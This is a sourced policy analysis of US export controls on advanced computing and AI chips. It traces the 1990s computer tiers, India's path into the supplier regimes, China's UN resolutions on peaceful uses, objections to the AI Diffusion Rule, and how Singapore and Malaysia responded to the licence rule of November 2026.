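India's government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build a supercomputer at home. Its engineers, led by the computer scientist Vijay Bhatkar, linked many cheap processors and divided each calculation among them. This avoided the hardest part of Cray's approach, which relied on a few extremely fast custom processors. C-DAC presented the PARAM 8000 in 1991 and later sold a few abroad.

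Indians often tell this story as proof that denial backfires. Denial did encourage India to develop its own skills, but the PARAM did not make the country self-sufficient. The processors in the first model came from the British company Inmos, and those in the PARAM 10000 of 1998 came from the American company Sun Microsystems. India could build an alternative to the machine it was refused because the parts were on open sale. Its weather forecasters went back to Cray once they could, and were using a new Cray X1E by 2006.

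Building a domestic substitute, as India did with the PARAM, is harder today. Washington refused India a finished computer, but a country refused AI chips lacks the components it would need to build a substitute, and BIS's rules for chip designers can make it harder for that country to produce its own chips.

### The computer tiers of 1995

President Clinton announced a new system for computer exports in October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996. Like the AI Diffusion Rule almost thirty years later, it divided the world into tiers and set limits on computing power, which were measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

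| Tier | Examples | Licence requirement in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, South Korea, Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | India, Pakistan, Israel, China, Russia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, and above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Virtual embargo |

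The tiers limited the power of each computer, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have capped a country's total computing power. A Brazilian university could buy as many machines below 10,000 MTOPS as it could afford. India, a democracy that had never sold nuclear weapons technology, had the same status as China and Russia. Israel, a close American partner, also had that status because Washington considered the risk that a country would build weapons as well as how friendly it was.

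The administration took much of its reasoning from *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They argued that a threshold must be above the level of computer that anyone can easily buy or assemble, since officials cannot control those machines, and below the level that important military work requires, since otherwise the control protects nothing. As ordinary computers improve, the lower limit rises towards the upper one, and eventually no useful threshold is left.

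That happened within a few years. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to exceed the limits, and Apple made an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. Buyers could also do what C-DAC had done and link ordinary machines into a cluster without any licensing review. The Clinton administration raised the limits repeatedly and merged the top two tiers in January 2001. By early 2002 the Tier 3 threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, had already called the system ineffective in the title of a December 2000 report. BIS replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006.

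The countries in the lower tiers had little to do with this. American computer makers lobbied for higher limits because they were losing sales, and technical progress strengthened their case. The tiers are therefore weak evidence that resentment abroad brings down a denial system, but they do show that such a system can weaken when its thresholds stay fixed and the targeted countries have substitutes. AI developers today need far more computing power than an office full of desktops can supply, so clusters of uncontrolled machines are a much poorer substitute than they were in 2000.

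### India joins the suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was created in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. India had made the plutonium for the test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London the next year. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. This excluded India, which had never signed the treaty and would not open its weapons plants to inspectors.

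In 1992 the US sanctioned India's space agency and a Russian company over the sale of rocket engine technology, and Russia then cut back the deal. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the US put many Indian organisations on its export blacklist. Indian officials and newspapers routinely called the suppliers' groups "technology denial regimes".

In the early 2000s, India was also still sponsoring UN General Assembly resolutions that called for negotiations among all interested states on "universally acceptable, non-discriminatory guidelines" for the transfer of dual-use technology. The resolutions took almost exactly the Non-Aligned position, and many of the supplier states voted against them.

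US policy towards India changed in July 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on civil nuclear cooperation. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. It did not have to give up its weapons or sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Bush administration wanted India as a partner, partly because of China's rise.

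The NSG still had to agree by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to resist, because the exemption was for the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. They gave way in September 2008, after heavy American pressure and after India restated its position on nuclear testing. NSG members could then sell to India's civilian nuclear programme.

India then applied to join the regimes. Italy reportedly held up India's entry to the MTCR in 2015 because of an unrelated dispute over two Italian marines whom India had accused of killing fishermen. India joined the MTCR in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. In August 2018 BIS moved it to country group A:5. India is still outside the NSG, mainly because China insists that new members sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty or meet criteria that do not yet exist.

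India joined the supplier regimes without getting the universal, non-discriminatory guidelines it had once demanded, and it did not make its membership conditional on opening the regimes to everyone else. It is still too simple to conclude that India objected only until the regimes let it in, because it had complained of exclusion all along and membership is a fair answer to that complaint. India had also tightly controlled its own nuclear exports for decades, so it could accept the suppliers' rules without changing its behaviour very much.

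Pakistan concluded that the exemption was a favour to one country and not a rule that others could use. It too applied to join the NSG in 2016, without success. For a government deciding how to respond to chip controls, India's history suggests that a country can object on principle and still be willing to settle for better treatment. It also suggests that strategic value to Washington may matter more than a clean record.

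The AI Diffusion Rule still put India in the middle tier, even though India was in Country Group A:5 and belonged to three supplier regimes. Membership gave India a say over the regimes' lists of missile parts and chemicals, but not over who could buy advanced chips.

### The peaceful-uses votes at the United Nations

China took up the complaint at the General Assembly in 2021, although it has belonged to the NSG since 2004. Its draft resolution went to the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament questions before the Assembly does. Kristin Huang of the *South China Morning Post* reported that 55 countries, including the United States, voted against it that November. Australia, Britain and the US had recently announced the AUKUS plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. One observer in Huang's article called the plan "a typical non-peaceful military exchange".

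The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Fewer than half of the participating countries supported it.

The General Assembly adopted a second resolution under the same title, 77/96, in December 2022. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, said after the committee stage that support had widened. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Pakistan, Cuba and Egypt spoke in favour. Li had told delegates before the vote that backing the text was not "an act of taking sides", according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly First Committee adopts Chinese-tabled draft resolution* (2022).

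Li had reason to expect some sympathy, because much of the language in the General Assembly's 2022 text came from the Non-Aligned Movement. The text repeats the movement's phrase about "undue restrictions" almost word for word, along with its call for control arrangements open to all states. It also urges governments not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", wording that echoes the Chemical Weapons Convention.

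China changed the wording for its third resolution, in 2024. The draft in the First Committee's 2024 report to the UN General Assembly describes the restrictions as "undue and increasing" and says that they affect member states in general, "especially developing countries", whereas the earlier complaint was about developing countries alone. The new version also condemns "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements. It fits China's own dispute with Washington much better than the old version did. China also softened its demand on membership. It had called for control arrangements to be open to every state, and now calls for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates".

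The committee approved this draft on 6 November 2024 by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions. Compared with the Assembly vote of 2021, support rose by 24 votes and opposition did not change. Seventeen more countries took part and seven fewer abstained, so China seems to have gained mostly from higher attendance. The comparison is rough because one vote was in committee and the other in the full Assembly.

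The opponents in 2024 included every member of the European Union and all 17 top-tier partners under the Diffusion Rule that have a UN seat (Taiwan has none). Forty of the NSG's 48 members voted against. Of the other eight, China, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Brazil and South Africa voted in favour, and Mexico and Serbia abstained.

No African country voted against the draft. Côte d'Ivoire and Madagascar abstained, and Madagascar later said it had meant to vote in favour. Latin American and Caribbean countries were far less united. Fifteen abstained, including Chile, Costa Rica and Mexico, and Argentina voted against it.

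Delegates also voted separately on two paragraphs. One contained the accusation of "undue and increasing restrictions". The other encouraged further dialogue, possibly leading to guiding principles. These votes reveal more than the total does about the countries that now need American licences for chips:

| Country | Accusation of undue restrictions | Further dialogue | Whole draft |
|---|---|---|---|
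| Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | For | For | For |
| Brazil, Singapore | Abstained | For | For |
| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | For | For |
| South Africa | For | For | For |
| Mexico, Chile | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Against | Abstained |

The accusation passed by only 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. Brazil, Singapore and the UAE were willing to discuss common principles for technology trade but not to endorse China's description of the problem. All three had reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, and Singapore is also a trading hub with its own export controls. By the time of the vote, 34 delegations, including Nigeria and Pakistan, had joined China in sponsoring the draft, but none of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 had done so.

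India's vote is the most striking, given the resolutions it used to sponsor. Its membership of three regimes may partly explain the vote. China is surely another reason, since the two countries have a disputed border and China keeps India out of the NSG. The roll-call doesn't show how much each motive mattered, so it doesn't prove that India has changed its mind about discrimination.

The 2022 and 2024 texts mention neither AI nor semiconductors, and a government could support them because of medical isotopes, vaccines or economic sanctions, so the votes were not a referendum on AI chips. Chinese officials have applied the texts more widely. Xinhua's *China welcomes UNGA's adoption of its proposed resolution* (2024) reports that when the Assembly adopted the third resolution in December 2024, a foreign ministry spokesperson said it urged "certain countries" to stop abusing export controls.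 In an October 2025 statement that also dealt with military AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that non-proliferation should not undermine any country's right to peaceful technology.

The First Committee approved a fourth resolution on 31 October 2026, Beijing time, and the business news outlet Yicai reported the foreign ministry's claim of broad international support. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December, and this time the ministry mentioned AI directly. According to Xinhua, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that AI was developing quickly while the technological gap between North and South was widening, and that building a technological "iron curtain" was unpopular. He said the resolution had again passed with a high vote but gave no figures, so his statement does not show whether support has grown since 2024. BIS's new chip rule took effect in the five weeks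 between the two votes. If Brazil or Singapore hardened its position in that period, the change would be better evidence of anger about chips than the vote total.

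## What third countries object to

Governments could use the UN resolutions on peaceful uses to complain about technology controls in general, but the AI Diffusion Rule gave them a specific policy to object to. The United States announced the rule on 13 January 2025, sorting countries, including Poland and Malaysia, into tiers. Many governments responded over the next four months.

Critics raised six objections. They said Washington treated countries unequally without explaining why, gave them no say, applied American law abroad, favoured its own companies, would hold back other countries' development, and acted against its own stated purpose. The evidence supports some of these objections much better than others.

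### Who protested, and what they asked for

On the day of the announcement, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners for technology and trade, said in their *Joint Statement* that the EU was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk", and so should be able to buy American AI chips "without limitations". The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* objected to the three countries' exclusion from the list of partners. Neither statement disputed Washington's right to restrict chips or asked for better treatment of anyone outside the EU.

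Other governments also sought better treatment for themselves. Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, said he would try to get the decision overturned (Swissinfo). Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked the US commerce secretary for waivers (Firstpost, *Israeli PM Benjamin Netanyahu asked US Secretary of Commerce for waivers*). An Indian official said the issue was "not an immediate crisis" and that India would raise it through an existing technology partnership with Washington (Outlook Business, *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission*).

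Malaysia was cautious. Just before the announcement, its science minister, Chang Lih Kang, told The Edge Malaysia (2025) that new restrictions would "definitely impact Malaysia". Three days afterwards, the deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, said that existing data centres would be unaffected and that the government would wait and see, according to The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia's existing data centres* (2025).

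American companies used much harsher language. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and Oracle warned that it would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a commentary in The Diplomat, predicted a "two-tiered world order". The European industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) defended the excluded EU countries, but its members include large American technology companies. These statements are poor evidence of what foreign governments thought, since the companies had sales to lose.

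The best-documented protests came from countries that regard themselves as friends of the United States. African and Latin American governments appeared much less in the coverage, although the rule put all of their countries outside the top tier. Their lower profile does not mean they agreed with the rule, because many had few advanced chips and no large orders that the caps would have stopped.

### Unequal treatment without an explanation

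Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the outgoing Biden administration could not give a "specific reason" for placing Poland in the second tier, according to a report on Froggyweb. The Polish embassy had asked for one, PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* notes. President Andrzej Duda said Poland had ended up among the countries Washington did not consider the "most trusted", in remarks translated by Small Wars Journal.

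Washington did give general criteria. A senior official quoted in *Biden administration unveils new rules for AI chip, model exports* (2025) said the partners were among America's closest security allies, had a documented record of protecting AI technology, and promoted uses of it that fit American security interests.

These criteria do not explain the list. Ireland, which is militarily neutral, was in the top tier, while 19 of NATO's 32 members were not. BIS had already placed Poland, Portugal and Switzerland in country group A:5 with its close partners. All EU members apply the same EU regulation on exports of dual-use goods, although each enforces it separately. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) point out in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), that the second tier included every country that had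 joined the EU since 2004. Enforcement may well be weaker in some of those countries, but BIS published no assessment that Poland could have checked or used to improve.

The tiers also divided the EU's single market. Under EU law, a German company can usually send a chip to Poland without an export licence, but if it had bought the chip as a top-tier company, the Diffusion Rule would have required it to get BIS's permission before passing the chip on to a Polish company. Members of the European Parliament raised this in a question to the Commission, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, likewise found that the tiers fractured the single market.

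This is one of the best-supported objections, and BIS partly conceded it in May 2025 when it said the rule would have damaged relations with the dozens of countries it downgraded. In the November 2026 rule, BIS gives the risk of diversion as its reason for singling out five countries, but it has not published the evidence against each of them.

### No say in the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Diffusion Rule and put it into legal effect on the same day, and only then invited comments. BIS argued that companies had time to study the rule and respond because they did not have to comply for another four months. Its docket held 67 comments by mid-May. Polskie Radio reported that Poland and other countries sent in their views.

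Commenters can get an interim rule changed, but they are arguing against a decision that officials have already made. The export control statute also exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult before making a rule, and from most judicial review. Americans had some of the same complaints. Senator Ted Cruz said the administration had drafted the restrictions without involving Congress or American companies, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*.

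Governments relied more on personal access to officials than on formal written comments. Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris. Switzerland hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, according to Swissinfo. BIS then dropped the rule two days before the comment period ended, so it cannot have weighed all the comments first. American technology companies were lobbying for the same result, so it is hard to say how much the foreign governments contributed.

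The objection is correct about formal procedure, but it overlooks the informal influence some governments had. A prime minister who can meet the commerce secretary has some say, but most countries in the middle tier had no comparable access.

### American law in foreign data centres

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips "destined to any location worldwide". It went further with model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and needs in order to run. US law would have covered the weights of the most powerful closed models trained on controlled chips, even if a foreign company had trained them in its own country. A Polish developer that trained such a model in Warsaw would have needed a licence to send the weights to Prague.

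BIS removed the control on weights in November 2026, but the new rule extends American authority in another way. WilmerHale observes that it appears to regulate remote computing services that non-Americans provide.

Foreign governments said surprisingly little about this in early 2025. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, did tell the *Financial Times* that the US wanted his country to "monitor every shipment" involving Nvidia chips, but he was preparing to meet that request. Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations* reports that he had formed a task force to tighten oversight of data centres.

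European governments had been far more combative in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that a state had no right under international law to control people abroad because their goods or technology came from that state. Several governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban that November.

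The US has a strong practical case for applying its export controls to shipments from other countries. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a control that applied only to shipments from the US would miss most of them. But the US needing this power to make its controls work doesn't settle whether it has a right to it. A government that accepts the aim of the controls could still prefer that Taiwan and Malaysia impose the restrictions under their own laws.

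### Security and commercial advantage

When asked why Switzerland was not among the closest allies, Parmelin openly questioned the motive: "Are they security concerns? Do they want to slow down development in Switzerland?" (quoted in Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*).

The American government was open about its economic aims. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo stressed security, saying the rules would keep the most advanced technology from adversaries while the US continued to share its benefits with partners.

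The restrictions were probably not meant simply to help American business, since they limited Nvidia's chip sales and Microsoft lobbied against them. German and Japanese cloud companies would have had nearly the same rights as American ones, which would also have had to keep half their computing power in the United States. The rule did favour cloud companies from top-tier countries over those from countries like India, and most of the largest cloud companies were American. That advantage may have been a welcome side effect of a policy meant mainly for security.

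The commercial motive is easier to see in later decisions. The November 2026 rule exempts American-owned companies from the licence requirement in the five countries, but not German or Japanese ones. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The fee does not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military. The evidence suggests that commercial interests have shaped who gets chips and on what terms, though it does not show that security was only a pretext.

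### Lasting harm to development

The restrictions would have had little immediate effect on most of the countries that protested. Standerski said Poland would use less than 10% of its limit in 2025 and that the limit would not halt Polish AI development that year or the next. He worried about the long term because he considered American decisions arbitrary and "often detached from established trade rules", as CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025) reports.

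A rough calculation shows why the cap could matter in the long term. If Poland had bought 5,000 H100s in 2025, ten percent of the default allocation, and its purchases had then grown 4.1-fold a year, as fast as the compute used to train the most notable models, it would have bought about 25,500 by the end of 2026. That would have left 24,500 for 2027, when it would have wanted another 84,000. Poland had no known plan to expand that fast, and BIS could have raised the cap, but a company deciding whether to build a data centre would have had to guess whether BIS would do so.

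India was also well below its limits. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* compared them with the government's IndiaAI mission, which planned to deploy 10,000 to 18,000 chips, but the comparison leaves out private demand. At an event described by Carnegie Endowment (2025), an executive of an American semiconductor company predicted that India would soon exceed the 50,000 cap. The executive had an interest in saying so, but the public programme alone would have used up to 36% of the allocation.

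Some fears were exaggerated. The Jerusalem Post suggested that the rule could affect a planned Israeli supercomputer with 1,000 graphics processors. If these were H100s, they would have totalled about 15.8 million TPP, below the 26.9 million that one buyer could import each year without a licence. A thousand of the newer B200s would have totalled about 36 million TPP, so Israel would have had to apply for a licence or spread the purchase over two years.

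*European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (Science|Business, 2025) reports similar alarm about training AI models on European supercomputers. Researchers from second-tier countries could still have used machines in Germany or Spain for most work, because the ban on renting out machines in top-tier countries applied only to training models so large that one run would have occupied any European public supercomputer for months.

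PISM raised the more plausible concern that second-tier countries might have to import the most advanced models because they could not train their own. BIS intended roughly that result for those models, but maintained that the caps left room for anything less advanced.

The Diffusion Rule could have done some harm even without being enforced. Israeli officials worried that it would hurt their country's reputation and that founders would start their companies elsewhere. Investors may avoid a country that Washington has publicly placed in a lower tier, but nobody has measured whether they did so in the four months before BIS abandoned the rule. Permanent damage is therefore unproven, and the case for long-term harm depends on how BIS uses its licensing powers from now on.

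### A purpose that American conduct contradicts

The Commission made a mild version of this objection in January 2025, when it argued that selling chips freely to the EU was in America's security interest. If the restrictions were meant to protect the West from China, it seemed strange to apply them to a close security partner. BIS had a reasonable answer, since Chinese buyers could obtain chips through companies in friendly countries.

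That answer became harder to give in January 2026, when BIS began to consider applications to sell chips better than the H100 to China. A year earlier, the Diffusion Rule had capped chip exports to Poland and India, partly because some of the chips might reach China.

In the Trump administration's defence, the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and a licensed sale to China, unlike smuggling, comes with conditions and an identified buyer. Supporters also argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will be slower to adopt Huawei's. The caps also came from a different administration, Biden's, and Trump's dropped them before it relaxed the policy on China.

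The change of president does not explain the November 2026 rule, though. Trump's BIS now requires licences for Malaysia and Brazil because of the risk that chips will end up in China, while it considers applications from China itself. The two policies can be consistent if Washington wants to control which chips China gets and how it gets them. But that is a different purpose from keeping powerful chips away from China, and it gives Malaysia less reason to accept the licence requirement.

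### What trade law says

Standerski's remark about trade rules raises a real legal question, because a system of tiers and caps conflicts with two principles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) unless an exception applies. The agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally prohibits restricting exports through quotas or licences. It also requires a member that gives one country a trade advantage to give all other members the same advantage.

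The security exception in Article XXI of the GATT allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include war or another "emergency in international relations", and trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military. The US maintains that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and held that panels can check whether those circumstances exist. In December 2022, other panels ruled that the exception did not cover American steel and aluminium tariffs.

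In December 2022, China brought a WTO complaint against the chip controls the US had introduced that October. The US replied that the WTO was not the right place to settle questions of national security, and by the end of 2025 the case had not moved beyond consultations. Even if China won, the ruling might not bind the US, which could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington has blocked the appointment of its judges.

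A third country might have had a better legal case than China. The US can plausibly connect chips sold to China with the Chinese military, but that connection is much weaker for chips sold to a Polish university. No third country is known to have filed a complaint about the Diffusion Rule, which never took practical effect. Controls on renting chips come under a separate WTO agreement, with a similar security exception, because remote computing is a service. The legality of the controls remains unsettled, and Washington would not accept any court's ruling on it.

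### What opinion surveys have measured

None of the well-known international surveys directly measures whether people in third countries consider the chip controls legitimate. That would require asking whether the US has the right to decide which countries may buy advanced chips, and whether those countries should follow its rules. The available polls ask about American leadership in much broader terms.

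The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys people in government, business, research, the media and civil society every year for its *State of Southeast Asia* report. One question asks whether ASEAN, the region's association, should choose China or the United States if it had to align with one of them. In 2024, 50.5% chose China. In the 2025 edition, which surveyed about 2,000 people in January and February, 52.3% chose the US, though more than 70% of respondents in Indonesia and Malaysia still preferred China.

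The 2025 survey provides little evidence of how people reacted to the Diffusion Rule, although it was under way when BIS published the rule. The respondents are not a random sample of the population, and the question does not mention chips. Malaysian and Indonesian respondents already favoured China by wide margins in 2024, when the war in Gaza was the region's leading geopolitical concern.

A Pew Research Center survey from early 2025 asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. A median of 37% trusted the United States, 53% the European Union and 27% China. Low trust in American regulation could make people less willing to accept American chip rules. But a Brazilian who doubts that the United States can regulate chatbots may have no opinion about who should license data centres, and may not know that Brazil needs a licence.

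## How Southeast Asia and Brazil have responded since November 2026

Surveys have not asked whether the United States may decide who buys AI chips, but five governments have recently had to decide how to respond when it does. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required licences to send the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. By early December, none of the five was known to have retaliated or told its companies to ignore the rule.

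### The American case against each country

BIS gives one general reason for all five, which is that it considers the risk that chips sent there will be diverted "unacceptable", according to A&O Shearman. More specific reasons have to be pieced together from other sources.

US officials had been worried about Malaysia and Thailand since at least mid-2025. The law firm Baker Botts' *Post Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy* points to a surge in chip shipments to the two countries and heavy investment in their data centres. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* reports that the US began working on a licence requirement for them in about July 2025.

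Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2024, but products shipped there accounted for less than 1%, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. A multinational company can pay from its Singapore office for servers it installs in another country, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling. But it does mean that invoices from Singapore are of little use in tracing where the chips went.

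Exame (2026) reports that American officials cited the rapid growth of Brazil's data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business as reasons for putting the country on the list. They did not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips to China. These reasons are rather weak, since Huawei also runs cloud services in Chile and Mexico, which BIS did not list.

Estimates of smuggling do not show whether BIS chose the right countries. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Both figures cover all routes, so they do not show how many chips passed through Malaysia, or whether any passed through Brazil.

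It is even harder to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent, which they could generally do legally before November. The Singaporean bank OCBC calculated that China-linked projects made up 38.4% of approved data-centre capacity in Thailand, according to a HeadTopics summary of a Thai press report. For Southeast Asia as a whole, Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) gives a range of 32% to 63%.

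The wide range probably reflects different definitions of a link. OCBC counted a project if it had Chinese origins, Chinese owners or a Chinese company as its main customer. That would include both a Chinese-owned data centre that serves mostly Thai banks and a Thai-owned one that rents all its chips to a developer in Beijing. The OCBC figure also covers approved capacity, some of which is not yet built.

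### The Megaspeed investigation

Much of the suspicion in late 2026 centred on Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company that also operates in neighbouring countries. Investigators are looking into whether Nvidia chips it bought were smuggled. Press reports alleged that a senior figure at the company worked for Chinese intelligence, which the Chinese government denied.

Public accounts conflict even on simple facts. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* cites a press report that Indonesian police had searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. An Indonesian official said the officers had found server racks but no graphics processors. The police confirmed the FBI's request but said they had not searched the office. Empty racks would not prove smuggling, because the chips could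 have been elsewhere in Indonesia or never have arrived.

The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist, along with companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. A listing is an administrative decision that does not require a conviction. The department described three of the listed companies as Malaysian, but Malaysia's government recognised only two of them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government still promised to tell data centres not to host or serve any of the blacklisted firms.

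Nvidia may then have gone further than BIS. On 26 November the *Financial Times* was reported to have found that the company was blocking shipments of AI servers to all four Southeast Asian countries. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) says the server makers Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Antara News' later *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) says Nvidia ordered the halt on 29 November, three days after the first reports.

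Neither Singapore nor Indonesia had confirmed the halt by 27 November. If the reports are accurate, a compliant data centre in Jakarta could lose its chips before BIS had looked at an application. It would also be hard to tell how much of the damage came from the rule and how much from Nvidia's caution after the scandal.

### Singapore offers help with checks

On 17 November, after Southeast Asian leaders met President Trump in Manila, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country could help American officials check companies and how they used advanced chips. CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* reports that he also said Singapore was "not here to implement or enforce" other countries' export controls.

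Wong did expect companies in Singapore to comply with foreign export controls that applied to them. He distinguished a company's obligations from the state's. Singapore had already followed this approach in 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. They brought the charges under Singapore's own law, alleging that the men had misled the suppliers about who would use the servers.

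On the same day as Wong's remarks, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for what Singapore calls "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. Teo also welcomed BIS's plan to brief companies on the requirements. Neither side announced how many chips Singapore would get or on what terms.

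Ten days later, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said the government was reviewing its rules and monitoring to keep Singapore from becoming a channel for illegal trade. He said Singapore could not investigate what happened abroad, so it needed other governments to provide evidence, The Business Times reported in *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*.

Singapore had its own reasons to cooperate. Its economy depends on foreign companies trusting it as a place to do business, and both Wong and Gan spoke of protecting that reputation. Wong thought the country could manage a fall in the number of chips passing through it, but he was more concerned about the chips that Singaporean companies and data centres use.

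### Malaysia tells operators to comply

Malaysia's government gave its companies the bluntest instructions. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators who were not prepared to follow American rules "should not operate in Malaysia", according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" a week later.

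Johari presented the rule as a condition of sale. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," he said. His ministry had received no official guidelines from Washington and knew only what it had read in the media. It planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once the guidelines arrived.

He was less willing to accept the smuggling accusations. He had not seen documents showing that tenants of Malaysian data centres had traded chips, and he said the government could not "simply accuse" them. Customs officials would check shipping records to find out whether anyone had sent processors abroad, when, and how many.

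Malaysia's trade ministry had already begun requiring a permit in July 2025 to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* dates this requirement to July 2026, but its description matches the 2025 measure, so the later year is probably a mistake. In July 2025, Washington was drafting its licence rule for Malaysia and Thailand, and Malaysia may have hoped to show that it could control the chips itself. If so, it delayed American restrictions by at most sixteen months.

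The permit applies to chips that leave Malaysia, but the authorities have no record of those that arrive. On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies buying them. Without such a list, an official inspecting a data centre cannot tell whether any chips are missing.

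Malaysia is also planning its own disclosure rules, which would fill this gap. Data centres would have to report how much electricity they use and how many graphics processors they import. The import requirement would cover only processors under American export controls, so a change to the American list would also change what Malaysian companies have to report. Johari announced the plan on 12 November, a few days before BIS issued its rule, so he cannot have been responding to the final text.

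The government is also drafting a broader data-centre law, which it expects to present to Parliament in 2027. Information about customers may be harder to collect than chip counts. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that many operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some provide only the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers and may not know who ultimately uses the computing power.

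On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on a different subject, chips made in Malaysia. He told Parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. It would not accept limits that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*.

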